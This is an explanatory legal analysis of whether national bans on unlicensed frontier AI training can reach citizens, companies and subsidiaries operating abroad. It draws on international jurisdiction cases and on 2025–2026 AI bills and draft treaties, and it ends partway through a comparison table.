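# Can a national ban on unlicensed frontier AI training bind citizens, firms and subsidiaries abroad?

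## A ban that follows nationals abroad, and the law of jurisdiction behind it

A frontier training ban is a law that forbids anyone without a licence from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Legislators express this threshold in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, such as 10^25. In the strictest proposals, only one organisation in the world, run jointly by governments, could hold a licence. Each state that joined the agreement (a member state) would forbid everyone else from frontier training under its own law. A state that stayed out (a non-member state) would have no such ban.

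A laboratory in a member state that cannot get a licence could get round the ban by founding a company in a non-member state and renting a data centre there. Or one of its engineers could resign, move abroad and join a foreign team doing the same work. The home state will want its ban to apply in both cases. But the work now takes place on the territory of another state, the host state, whose government has made no commitment to prevent it and may even have issued a permit. The law of jurisdiction determines how far the home state can still forbid the work and what it can do to people who ignore the prohibition.

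Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one of the plainest versions of the single-developer idea. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but one they quote is systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) MAGIC would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and its signatories would impose a moratorium on all training runs above a set size elsewhere. They would enforce it mainly by controlling access to hardware. They would require cloud-computing companies to block runs above the threshold "within their national jurisdictions", and would restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement.

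Neither measure deals with an engineer who flies abroad to train a model. A duty on cloud companies covers only data centres at home. An export control slows a non-member state's purchases, but it does nothing about chips already there or foreigners who come to use them. The plan's one duty that would follow a person abroad is a non-compete clause, which would keep scientists who left MAGIC out of similar projects. It would cover only people who had worked at MAGIC, and most of the world's AI engineers would not have.

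Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside the "specific legislative strategies and rules" that a ban would need. They expect the regime to begin with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries, and later grow into a treaty. On that path, the gap matters most at the start, when nearly every state would be a non-member. Some later AI bills and draft treaties fill part of it, but all of them must work within older rules about whose conduct a state may regulate, and where.

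### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers divide a state's authority into parts. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) describes the three parts used in the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a 2018 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practitioners. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply those rules through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience, for example by arrest or seizure. Different rules govern each, and a state can easily have the power to prescribe where it has no power to enforce.

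The classic authority for that difference is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, when the Lotus reached Constantinople, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting it to try a Frenchman for something he had done aboard a French ship. Turkey argued that it could try anyone unless a rule of international law prohibited it.

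Turkey won on the president's casting vote. The court reasoned that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty permits it. But it also reasoned that, inside its own territory, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws and its courts' jurisdiction to acts that took place elsewhere, subject only to specific prohibitions.

Applied to AI, this means that a member state's parliament may make it a crime for its citizens to take part in a training run in a non-member state. Its courts may try a citizen who comes home, but its police may not enter the foreign data centre. Turkey could try Demons because the Lotus sailed on to Constantinople. If the captain had turned back to France, Turkey would have had the same jurisdiction to prescribe, but it would have been of very little use.

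Lawyers today do not lean on the whole of the freedom that the *Lotus* court described. Under section 407 of the Restatement (Fourth), as Ryngaert reports, customary international law lets a state prescribe if it has a "genuine connection" with the thing it regulates. The recognised connections are these:

- Territory: a state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders.
- Effects: it may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within its borders.
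- Nationality: it may regulate what its own nationals do, wherever they do it.
- Protection of the state: it may regulate a narrow class of acts by foreigners abroad against its security or other basic interests, such as spying or forging its currency.
- Universality: any state may punish a few offences of concern to all states, such as piracy, genocide and torture, with no link to the offender, the victim or the place.

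A state cannot rely on territorial jurisdiction once the laboratory has moved abroad, or on universal jurisdiction, because no state classes training a model with piracy. A treaty could require its parties to prosecute or extradite anyone they found who had done unlicensed frontier training, as treaties on torture and some terrorist acts already require for those crimes. But scholars disagree on whether such clauses are evidence of a general right or only a bargain among the parties, and a state outside the treaty would take the second view.

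Jurisdiction based on effects looks more promising, because the case for a ban is that a dangerous system would not stay where its makers built it. Section 409, reprinted on H2O's open casebook page for *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, covers conduct with "a substantial effect" inside the regulating state. The 1987 version, in section 402 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, also covered conduct "intended to have" such an effect. But a training ban punishes the run before anyone has come to harm, and the engineer will usually intend none. A prosecutor would have to stretch the meaning of "effect" to include the risk itself.

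The protective basis does not have that weakness, because the state need not prove that any effect occurred or that anyone intended one, according to the Restatement's comments, which a Japanese study group translated in *アメリカ合衆国対外関係法第4リステイトメント（3）* (2025). The comments also list the acts that states generally agree this basis covers: espionage, certain terrorist acts, the murder of officials, counterfeiting, the falsification of official documents, perjury before consuls, and plots against immigration or customs law. A government could argue for adding unlicensed training to that list, but it would be the only one doing so for some time.

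Nationality is a firm legal basis for applying the ban abroad. Section 410 of the Restatement, which the same open casebook prints beside the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Walczak* (1986), recognises a state's authority over the "conduct, interests, status, and relations of its nationals outside its territory". The Restatement's comments describe this as one of the oldest and least disputed bases of jurisdiction. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) explains that it depends on the nationality of the person who acts, regardless of who the victim is. Some states extend the principle to foreigners who live in their territory, and some prosecute people who became nationals only after the act. The ban would probably not bind an engineer who gave up both citizenship and residence before the training run began.

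American courts had accepted all this for citizens by 1932, when the Supreme Court decided *Blackmer v. United States*. Harry Blackmer, an American, had moved to France in 1924. A US consul served him there with two subpoenas to testify at a criminal trial in Washington, but he stayed in Paris. The trial court fined him $30,000 for each refusal and took the money from property of his that it had seized in the United States, as a 1926 statute allowed. The Supreme Court upheld the fines. It reasoned that Blackmer still owed allegiance to the United States, so American law could still bind him. Whether a particular statute did so was a question "of construction, not of legislative power".

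The US government only delivered a notice to Blackmer in Paris, which the court did not regard as an invasion of French rights. All the coercion took place in the United States. A member state could use the same method against an engineer who had left a house or shares behind. If the engineer had moved all their assets out, the state would have to wait for them to return or ask the host state for extradition.

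The host state may complain that another state's ban unreasonably overrides its policy on its own soil. The Restatement (Third) would have given that complaint legal force, since it treated reasonableness as a limit that customary international law places on every basis of jurisdiction. The Restatement (Fourth) keeps reasonableness only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that reasonableness is not custom, because too few states have treated it as binding, but argues that it still follows from general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. The host state therefore has an argument, but a member state that bans its own citizens from training frontier AI abroad has a much stronger one.

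### When a company is a national

The International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1970) set out rules for determining a company's nationality in the *Barcelona Traction* case. Barcelona Traction operated in Spain but was incorporated in Canada and had its registered office there. Belgium said its nationals held 88 per cent of the shares, and it sued Spain on their behalf after a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948.

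The court rejected the claim because the injury was to the company, and the company was Canadian. The traditional rule assigns a company to the state under whose law it is incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office. Some governments take up a company's case only if it also has, for example, its head office or a majority of its shareholders in the country, but the court found that no such test was generally accepted. It also held that a company and its owners are separate, so a shareholder has no right to the company's assets and cannot stand in its place as long as the company exists. The court saw no fair way to decide the matter by ownership, because on equitable grounds an owner of 1 per cent would have as good a claim as an owner of 90 per cent.

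If an American laboratory incorporates a subsidiary in a non-member state and gives it a registered office there, the subsidiary is ordinarily a national of that state, even if the laboratory owns every share. If the United States, as a member state, then forbids "its nationals" to do frontier training, the ban binds the laboratory but not the subsidiary that operates the servers.

How far this applies to a training ban is arguable. *Barcelona Traction* was about which government may bring a claim for an injured company, and a state might argue that it needs a weaker link to regulate a company than to sue on its behalf. The Restatement's comments list two common tests of company nationality, the place of incorporation and the seat or centre of control, and the second could cover a subsidiary managed from San Francisco. But the comments also record that some states have objected to any test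 other than incorporation and registered office, particularly over export controls, the controls that a training ban would most resemble.

The ICJ accepted an exception. In special circumstances, international law may "lift the corporate veil", which means disregarding the separate company and looking at the people behind it. National courts already do this to prevent, among other things, "the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations". The exception could plausibly cover a shell company that appeared in a non-member state a month after the ban with the old staff and code, but not a foreign subsidiary that had run its own research for ten years.

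The home state can also regulate its citizens and the parent company instead of the subsidiary. It can forbid the parent to pay for the training run, direct it or supply the code, and forbid citizens to work on the run, whoever employs them. US sanctions law has gone further and bound some foreign subsidiaries directly, over other governments' protests.

### National habits

International law permits a state to regulate its nationals abroad and lets each state decide how much to do so. The *Lotus* court observed that nearly all legal systems punish some offences committed elsewhere, "in ways which vary from State to State". For a training ban, the important variation is in the default rule for whether an offence applies abroad when the statute does not say.

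As a general rule, Article 113-6 of the French Penal Code applies French criminal law to any *crime* (the gravest class of offence) that a French national commits abroad, but to a *délit* (the middle class) only if the host state also punishes the conduct. Section 7 of the German Criminal Code covers an offence that a German commits abroad if the act is also criminal where it happens, or if no state's criminal law applies there. Section 5 lists offences to which German law applies regardless of the host state's law. Article 7 of China's Criminal Law covers offences by Chinese citizens abroad regardless of the host state's law, though the authorities may choose not to pursue those with a maximum penalty of three years or less.

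Dual criminality, the requirement that both states treat the conduct as a crime, is a problem for a frontier training ban because non-member states have not agreed to forbid the training. If the German parliament only made unlicensed training an ordinary offence, a German engineer working in a non-member state where the training was lawful would commit no German offence. To cover that engineer, parliament would have to add the offence to the section 5 list or write an equivalent clause. France would have to do something similar or classify the offence as a *crime*. Nothing in international law prevents this. According to the Restatement's comments, states seem to accept dual criminality as a courtesy to one another, not as an obligation.

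Britain and the United States start from the opposite default, that a criminal ban applies only at home. The *Lotus* court described British law as keeping to the territorial principle in criminal matters, and Parliament still generally writes an express clause when it wants an offence to cover acts abroad, as it did for murder and manslaughter by British subjects in section 9 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861. American courts apply a presumption against extraterritoriality, reading a federal statute as covering only conduct inside the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The same one-sentence ban, enacted by both China and the United States, could therefore bind a Chinese citizen working in a non-member state but not an American colleague there.

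### An American, a Bahamian permit and 21 dolphins

The presumption defeated a prosecution in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Mitchell* (1977). The statute in that case, the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972, was structured much like a training ban. It imposed a general moratorium on catching marine mammals, let a government department grant permits for approved purposes, and made it a crime to catch them without a permit.

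In 1974 Jerry Mitchell, an American, caught 21 dolphins within three miles of the Bahamian coast. The Bahamian owner of a marine attraction in Nassau had obtained a Bahamian work permit for him and meant to export the animals to Britain. The attraction paid Mitchell $800 for each dolphin, and none went to the United States. An American fisheries official had warned Mitchell beforehand that the moratorium barred US citizens from capturing marine mammals anywhere, but his lawyer advised him that the work in the Bahamas would be lawful, and he went ahead. Prosecutors brought 32 counts, the jury convicted him on 24, and the judge sentenced him to ninety days in custody and a year of probation.

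The licensing officials did not seem sure where their scheme applied. The official in charge of permits first testified that his office did not issue permits in other countries, but when recalled to the stand, he testified that he had issued them for Mexico and Canada.

A magistrate had earlier upheld the charges on the effects principle. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1976), the magistrate reasoned that the United States may punish acts wholly outside its territory if they are meant to cause, and do cause, detrimental effects inside it. The appeal was decided on a different question. Mitchell conceded that Congress had the power to control what Americans do overseas, as *Blackmer* and similar cases required him to, but denied that Congress had used it.

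The Fifth Circuit took this in two stages, beginning with *United States v. Bowman*, a 1922 Supreme Court decision about frauds on the US government carried out on the high seas and in Brazil. Under *Bowman*, courts may infer from the nature of an offence that Congress meant to cover foreign conduct. They may do so when a territorial limit would "greatly curtail the scope and usefulness of the statute" because people can commit the offence as easily abroad as at home. The Fifth Circuit did not think conservation statutes supported that inference. Such a statute rests on a state's control over its own natural resources, and other states, which have the same control over theirs, may balance use and protection differently. States usually settle such differences by negotiation.

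The nature of the law did not help the prosecution, so the presumption applied, and the court looked for a clear sign that Congress meant the Act to apply abroad. The Act defined the moratorium as a "complete cessation" of taking marine mammals, and the government argued that "complete" meant worldwide. The court rejected this because broad language that doesn't mention geography is not enough. It relied on *Foley Bros. v. Filardo* (1949), in which the Supreme Court held that a statute imposing an eight-hour day under "every contract" of a certain kind with the US government did not cover American employees in Iraq and Iran.

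The rest of the Act and its legislative history also suggested that the moratorium did not extend to foreign territory. The Act's specific prohibitions covered the high seas and the lands and waters under US jurisdiction, but not foreign territory. Its permit system required scientific evidence that American officials had no obvious means of gathering in another country's waters. Congress had discussed the hunting of baby harp seals off Canada in detail, but it banned only the import of the skins, when it could have forbidden Americans to join the hunt. The members who added the moratorium on the House floor never mentioned territory in the debate. The court also wrote that it is "no small matter" for the United States to countermand, in effect, another nation's permit.

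That left the agency's regulation, which applied the ban on catching to "any person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and set no geographical limit. The wording was broad enough to cover Mitchell, but the court held that an agency cannot extend a criminal prohibition further than the statute does, and it reversed the conviction.

Most of this applies to AI with little change. Suppose Congress enacted that no person may train a model above 10^25 FLOP without a federal licence, without saying where the ban applies. "No person" is as all-inclusive as "every contract" was. A licensing office that relies on inspections and security audits would face the same difficulty abroad that the court saw for the fisheries service, because it could not inspect a data centre without the host state's consent. If the office tried to fix the omission with a rule covering all US citizens wherever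 they were, the rule would fail for the same reason as the regulation in Mitchell.

The comparison is weaker in one respect. The court gave weight to the fact that dolphins in Bahamian waters are a Bahamian resource. A model trained in the Bahamas is not a local resource in the same sense, because its developers could copy it anywhere within hours. Anyone with money can also move a training run to another country's data centres far more easily than they could move a dolphin-catching business. A prosecutor could therefore argue from *Bowman* that a purely domestic ban would be close to useless. That argument is better than the one the government had in 1977, but the Supreme Court has since narrowed the scope for making it.

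### The present American test

The modern doctrine comes from three US Supreme Court decisions. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Court refused to apply the main US securities-fraud provision to foreign investors' purchases of an Australian bank's shares on a foreign exchange. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a suit over an alleged money-laundering scheme, it set out a two-step inquiry. *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023) restated and tightened those steps. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from a former distributor that used its trademarks around the world, and the Court set the judgment aside.

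At the first step, a court asks whether Congress has "affirmatively and unmistakably instructed" that the provision should apply to foreign conduct. If it has, the provision applies abroad and the inquiry ends. General references to foreign matters are not enough. The trademark statute defined commerce as all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate, which must include much foreign commerce, and the court still found that definition insufficient. By that standard, a ban on training by "any person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" would be at risk of failing the first step, because the phrase identifies people but does not mention acts in foreign territory.

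If there is no such instruction, the court moves to the second step and asks whether the case is domestic. It identifies the "focus" of the provision, then the conduct relevant to that focus, and then where that conduct occurred. If it occurred in the United States, the claim may proceed even though other conduct occurred abroad. In *Abitron* the relevant conduct was the use of the mark in commerce, so only domestic uses counted. All nine justices agreed that the judgment could not stand, but as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct* reports, they divided sharply over how to frame the test. Four would have asked where consumers were likely to be confused. Applied to AI, their approach might let a court consider where the danger from a model falls, whereas under the majority's approach the court must look to where the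 prohibited conduct occurred.

*Bowman* has survived these cases, at least formally, and a prosecutor whose statute lacks a clause on foreign conduct would most likely rely on it, but its scope is doubtful. In *United States v. Vilar* (2013), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the presumption applies to criminal statutes too, and confined *Bowman* to laws that protect the government's right to defend itself. Unlicensed training is hard to describe as a fraud on the government. A prosecutor could call it a threat to national security, but after *Abitron* a judge would probably want Congress to have said so.

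The presumption against extraterritoriality concerns what Congress meant, not what international law allows, so it applies even where no foreign law conflicts with the American one. For the same reason, clear statutory language settles the matter in an American court. Ryngaert notes that a federal statute controls there even when it puts the United States in breach of international law. A ban on AI training by US citizens abroad would not need that rule, because international law already allows a state to regulate its nationals abroad. But the ban would need a clause stating that it applies to US citizens and companies wherever the training takes place.

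Without the clause, the statute's reach would depend largely on its choice of verb. An American in Ohio might start a training run on a rented cluster in a non-member state. If the statute punishes "training", defence lawyers will argue that the training happened where the chips were. If it punishes anyone who "directs or assists" training, the relevant conduct happened in Ohio, and the case is domestic at the second step. Neither wording would cover a colleague who flew out and typed the same commands beside the cluster.

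## What AI bills and draft treaties say about training abroad

Members of the US Congress have already proposed a ban that raises these problems. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

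The bill would also pause work on less capable systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

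The department could presumably charter several companies, so this regime is looser than one with a single licensed developer. An American laboratory would have the most reason to move its training abroad during the pause, when it could not get a charter and did not know when it could apply for one.

### Bans on any "person or entity"

S. 5493 would cover systems well short of superintelligence, as Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, noted in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics and would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Schlangen points out that the sponsors' own press release credits today's models with automating research, so the ban would probably apply to whatever a frontier laboratory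 trained next.

People who broke these rules, or tried to get round them, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Recklessness would be enough for a criminal conviction, according to Schlangen. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". American authorities could dissolve a laboratory incorporated in Delaware, but not its subsidiary in a non-member state, because the subsidiary exists under that state's law.

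The sponsors' summary mentions other countries only in terms of foreign policy. The United States would pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". Three weeks earlier, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, had promised a ban "at home and around the world".

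A statement of foreign policy does not create a crime. In the summary, the prohibition applies to any "person or entity". Unless another clause extended it to Americans abroad, a court would probably apply the presumption against extraterritoriality and confine it to the United States, as the court did with the dolphin moratorium in *Mitchell*. A defence lawyer could cite the foreign-policy provisions as evidence that Congress meant to deal with training abroad through diplomacy and export controls, and to impose prison sentences only for conduct in the United States. A prosecutor would reply that "anywhere in the world" shows that Congress was worried about training outside the country, but after *Abitron* such a general phrase would probably not be enough to rebut the presumption.

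Some of the bill's verbs would still cover people involved in training abroad. A director in California who approved a payment to a subsidiary's training run would "fund" the system from inside the United States. An engineer who brought a copy of the model home would "possess" it in the United States. A relocated laboratory that sold access to American customers would arguably "deploy" it there. An engineer who moves abroad, works for a foreign employer and brings nothing back is the most likely to fall outside the bill.

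The sponsors describe the 20-year penalty as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Section 832 of title 18 of the US Code sets a 20-year maximum for taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. Its next subsection expressly gives federal courts jurisdiction over the offence when it happens abroad, and the sponsors' bill would need a similar provision to cover training abroad.

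S. 5493 is unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. But Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI would be a priority in the next Congress, Reason reported. The sponsors therefore have a chance to specify where the next ban applies.

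A British bill raises a similar difficulty. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, drafted the bill. A news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, describes its aim as preventing such development "within the UK and beyond".

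A British statute could affect development beyond the UK by making it an offence for British nationals and companies to build superintelligence in other countries, or by telling ministers to seek a treaty. The bill's prohibition does not specify a place, so under the British default it would probably not cover work done abroad. The bill's supporters have put more effort into the treaty. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking the government to back the bill, use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, and build "a coalition of the willing".

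The government said the bill was not the right approach. That response probably matters more than the bill's wording, because private members' bills very rarely become law even when ministers do not oppose them. The House of Commons had scheduled the second reading for 13 November.

### A ban written for Americans in China

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Of the AI bills, it goes furthest in regulating Americans abroad. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, gave the bill's purpose as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The bill shows how Congress might draft a ban on AI work that applies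 by nationality, though it doesn't involve licences or FLOP thresholds.

The bill's central provision would make it a crime for a "United States person" to intentionally conduct AI research or development in the People's Republic of China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It would also forbid such work anywhere if done for, on behalf of or in collaboration with a Chinese "entity of concern". These entities include universities and laboratories organised under Chinese law, companies with their headquarters or main stock listing in China, and the Chinese government. Attempting, conspiring to commit or aiding the offence would also be a crime. A parallel clause would forbid transferring information about AI research to or from the same places and bodies.

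The presumption against extraterritoriality would not prevent the prosecution of an American who works in Shanghai. The offence consists of conduct in China, so no court could read it as confined to the United States.

The outcome is less clear for an American who works for a Chinese company in Singapore, because that part of the offence doesn't mention foreign territory. The prosecution would rely on the definition of a United States person, which includes certain individuals "wherever located or employed". But that phrase is poorly drafted. It belongs to a clause about a person who is a "protected individual" (an immigration law category that includes citizens, permanent residents and refugees) "and" an alien with permanent residence. Read literally, the clause requires someone to be both, which excludes American citizens because they are not aliens. Citizens still count as United States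 persons because the bill also adopts a definition from the Cuba embargo legislation of 1992 that includes them, but that definition lacks the words "wherever located or employed". A judge would probably understand what Hawley meant, but the defence in a criminal case could contest the wording. A training ban could avoid the problem by attaching the phrase to citizens directly.

The bill goes further with subsidiaries. A United States person would include any "person or corporation controlled by" another United States person. Hawley took the definition of control from the regulations under which the US government reviews foreign investment. Under those regulations, control means the power to decide important matters in a company, and a dominant minority of the votes, a board seat or a contract can be enough. An Irish company could therefore become a United States person if an American laboratory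 held 40 per cent of its votes and the rest were spread among small investors. If that company, working in Dublin, then wrote a paper on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing, it would commit a crime under US law.

This would make it easier to stop a laboratory from working through a foreign company, because the subsidiary itself would be the offender and a prosecutor would not have to show that the American parent had directed or paid for the work. But it treats the subsidiary as American, when under the ordinary rule in *Barcelona Traction* it is Irish. Ireland could object that Congress was regulating an Irish company's conduct in Ireland, and it would have a better case than if Congress had regulated only the parent.

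The penalties are mostly financial. A company would face a fine of up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million. Both would forfeit federal licences, contracts, grants and benefits, and would be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for three times its losses, but only in a district where the defendant lived, had an agent or could be found. Hawley's bill sets no prison term for the research offence, but its separate prohibitions on exports and investment refer to statutes that allow up to 20 years in prison.

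Because the research offence carries no prison term, the United States would struggle to extradite an engineer who has settled abroad. Extradition treaties normally cover only offences that carry at least a year in prison, so the host state would ordinarily have no duty to surrender the engineer, even if it had an identical ban. The United States would have to collect the fine from the engineer's property in the United States, as it did with Harry Blackmer. The bill would also add the offence to the immigration statute's list of "aggravated felonies", so a foreigner with American permanent residence who was convicted could be deported and permanently barred from citizenship.

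Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would stifle innovation and damage the technical dominance it was meant to protect. The bill's definitions partly support that criticism. AI would include any software or process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which is broad enough to cover a spreadsheet, and the bill sets no minimum size. An American in Zurich who published a modest statistical method with a colleague employed by a Chinese university would commit the offence. A ban limited to training runs above 10^25 FLOP would affect far fewer people, so the criticism is a much weaker argument against applying such a ban to people abroad.

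The bill's last recorded step was referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, according to the tracking site wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. Like S. 5493, it will lapse in January. Some American export and investment rules already restrict AI work abroad without a new offence.

### "Any entity within its jurisdiction"

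The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty. Article IV of the version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about that risk, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Each member state would promise not to conduct such runs or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them.

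This limit is ten times stricter than the one in S. 5493. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI report on the plan, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Repeating either run would breach the treaty but fall below the threshold for the American bill's pause. The treaty would also have no standing licensed developer like MAGIC, although two thirds of its executive council could approve exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

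Article IV binds states, so an engineer would face punishment only under a criminal law that a state passed to carry it out. The article doesn't define "jurisdiction", so it is unclear whether that law would have to cover the state's nationals abroad. If the word means jurisdiction to prescribe (the power to make law), it includes nationals everywhere, and a member state that let its companies train above the limit in a non-member state would be in breach. If it means the territory a state controls, the member state would not be in breach.

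The rest of the article supports the narrower meaning. A member state would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP by any entity within its jurisdiction before they began. It would also have to hand over the training code, give the treaty's inspectors supervised access to all the data, and supply copies of the model on request. A government can promise those things for a data centre on its own soil, but not for a company that one of its citizens runs in a state that refuses inspection. Since the article uses the same phrase for the reporting duty and the ban, a lawyer would expect it to mean the same thing in both.

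Other treaties support the narrower reading. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone within its parties' "jurisdiction", and in *Banković v. Belgium* (2001), a case about a NATO air raid on Belgrade, the European Court of Human Rights held that the word is primarily territorial. A state that wanted the wider reading could appeal to the AI treaty's purpose, because a ban does little to prevent superintelligence if a company can escape it by moving its staff. The state could add that a duty not to "permit" conduct does not require it to succeed in preventing that conduct. It might be enough to make the conduct a crime for nationals abroad and prosecute those who come home.

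Two other words would cause trouble even on the wider meaning. "Entity" suggests an organisation, and an engineer employed by a foreign company does not obviously "conduct" its training run. The ban could therefore cover an American company's branch in a non-member state but not an American who worked there for another employer. Another clause requires any member state that "discovers" a run above the limit to report and halt it, but omits the phrase about jurisdiction. Taken literally, a member would have to halt even a run on another country's territory, though the drafters probably had domestic runs in mind. Negotiators could clear all this up by adding a sentence that names nationals, as some arms-control treaties do.

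Scher and colleagues mostly treat training in a non-member state as a problem with that state rather than with the people who go there. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country, and they do not think a smaller agreement would hold for long. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably reach the same point within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. So they would offer reluctant governments security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The measures they list against governments that still refused are sanctions, visa bans, export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and, if necessary, action to disrupt the development itself.

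Focusing on chips is reasonable because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An engineer who emigrated could do little frontier training if the new host country could not obtain the chips.

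But the report also acknowledges that better algorithms make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable, so it proposes restricting some AI research as well as training, partly through legal prohibitions. Export controls on chips cannot stop researchers from taking algorithmic ideas abroad. If smaller training runs become more dangerous, a member state has more reason to forbid its nationals to take such knowledge to a non-member state, and chip controls become a weaker substitute for that ban.

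### Reaching developers through the home market

A state can also regulate foreign AI developers without relying on nationality. About a month after rejecting Sobel's ban, the British government proposed to do this in an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and sanction those that refuse.

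The clause would apply to a model because important services in Britain use it. If an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, Smith writes, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The clause could therefore cover a Californian developer with no British staff, but it might not cover a British engineer who trained a model in a non-member state if no British service used that model. To inspect the Californian laboratory, ministers would in practice depend on the company's cooperation or on what it stood to lose in Britain.

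Smith objects that Britain needs foreign developers more than they need Britain. The country has no general-purpose model developer of its own, and rules of this kind may make foreign companies slower to release their models there. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. That is a serious drawback for a government that wants access to new models. Using market access to enforce a training ban also has a weakness, because a developer can give up its British customers and still train an equally dangerous model.

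The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a similar method on a larger market. Article 2 applies it to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also covers providers and users of AI systems based elsewhere if the output is used in the EU. A provider based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there, which gives regulators someone within their territory to deal with.

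The Act also has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but crossing it is legal. A model above the threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties apply wherever the model was trained. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, says that providers should also follow its copyright rules wherever they train.

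The EU AI Act's rules apply only once a model reaches Europe. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A French citizen could therefore train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a non-member state and keep it there without breaching the Act. A company with no European staff would have to comply if it sold even a smaller model in Paris. This is sensible for safety rules on products that Europeans use, but a training ban would need a different trigger because it is meant to stop the model from existing.

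| Text | Who it would bind | Conduct | Treatment of training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 (Sanders and Casar) | Any person or entity | Advanced AI work at 10^25 FLOP or more during the pause, or later without a charter; superintelligence permanently | Foreign policy and export controls, in the sponsors' summary |
| Sobel bill | Developers and operators of superintelligence | Development, deployment and operation | An express clause would normally be necessary |
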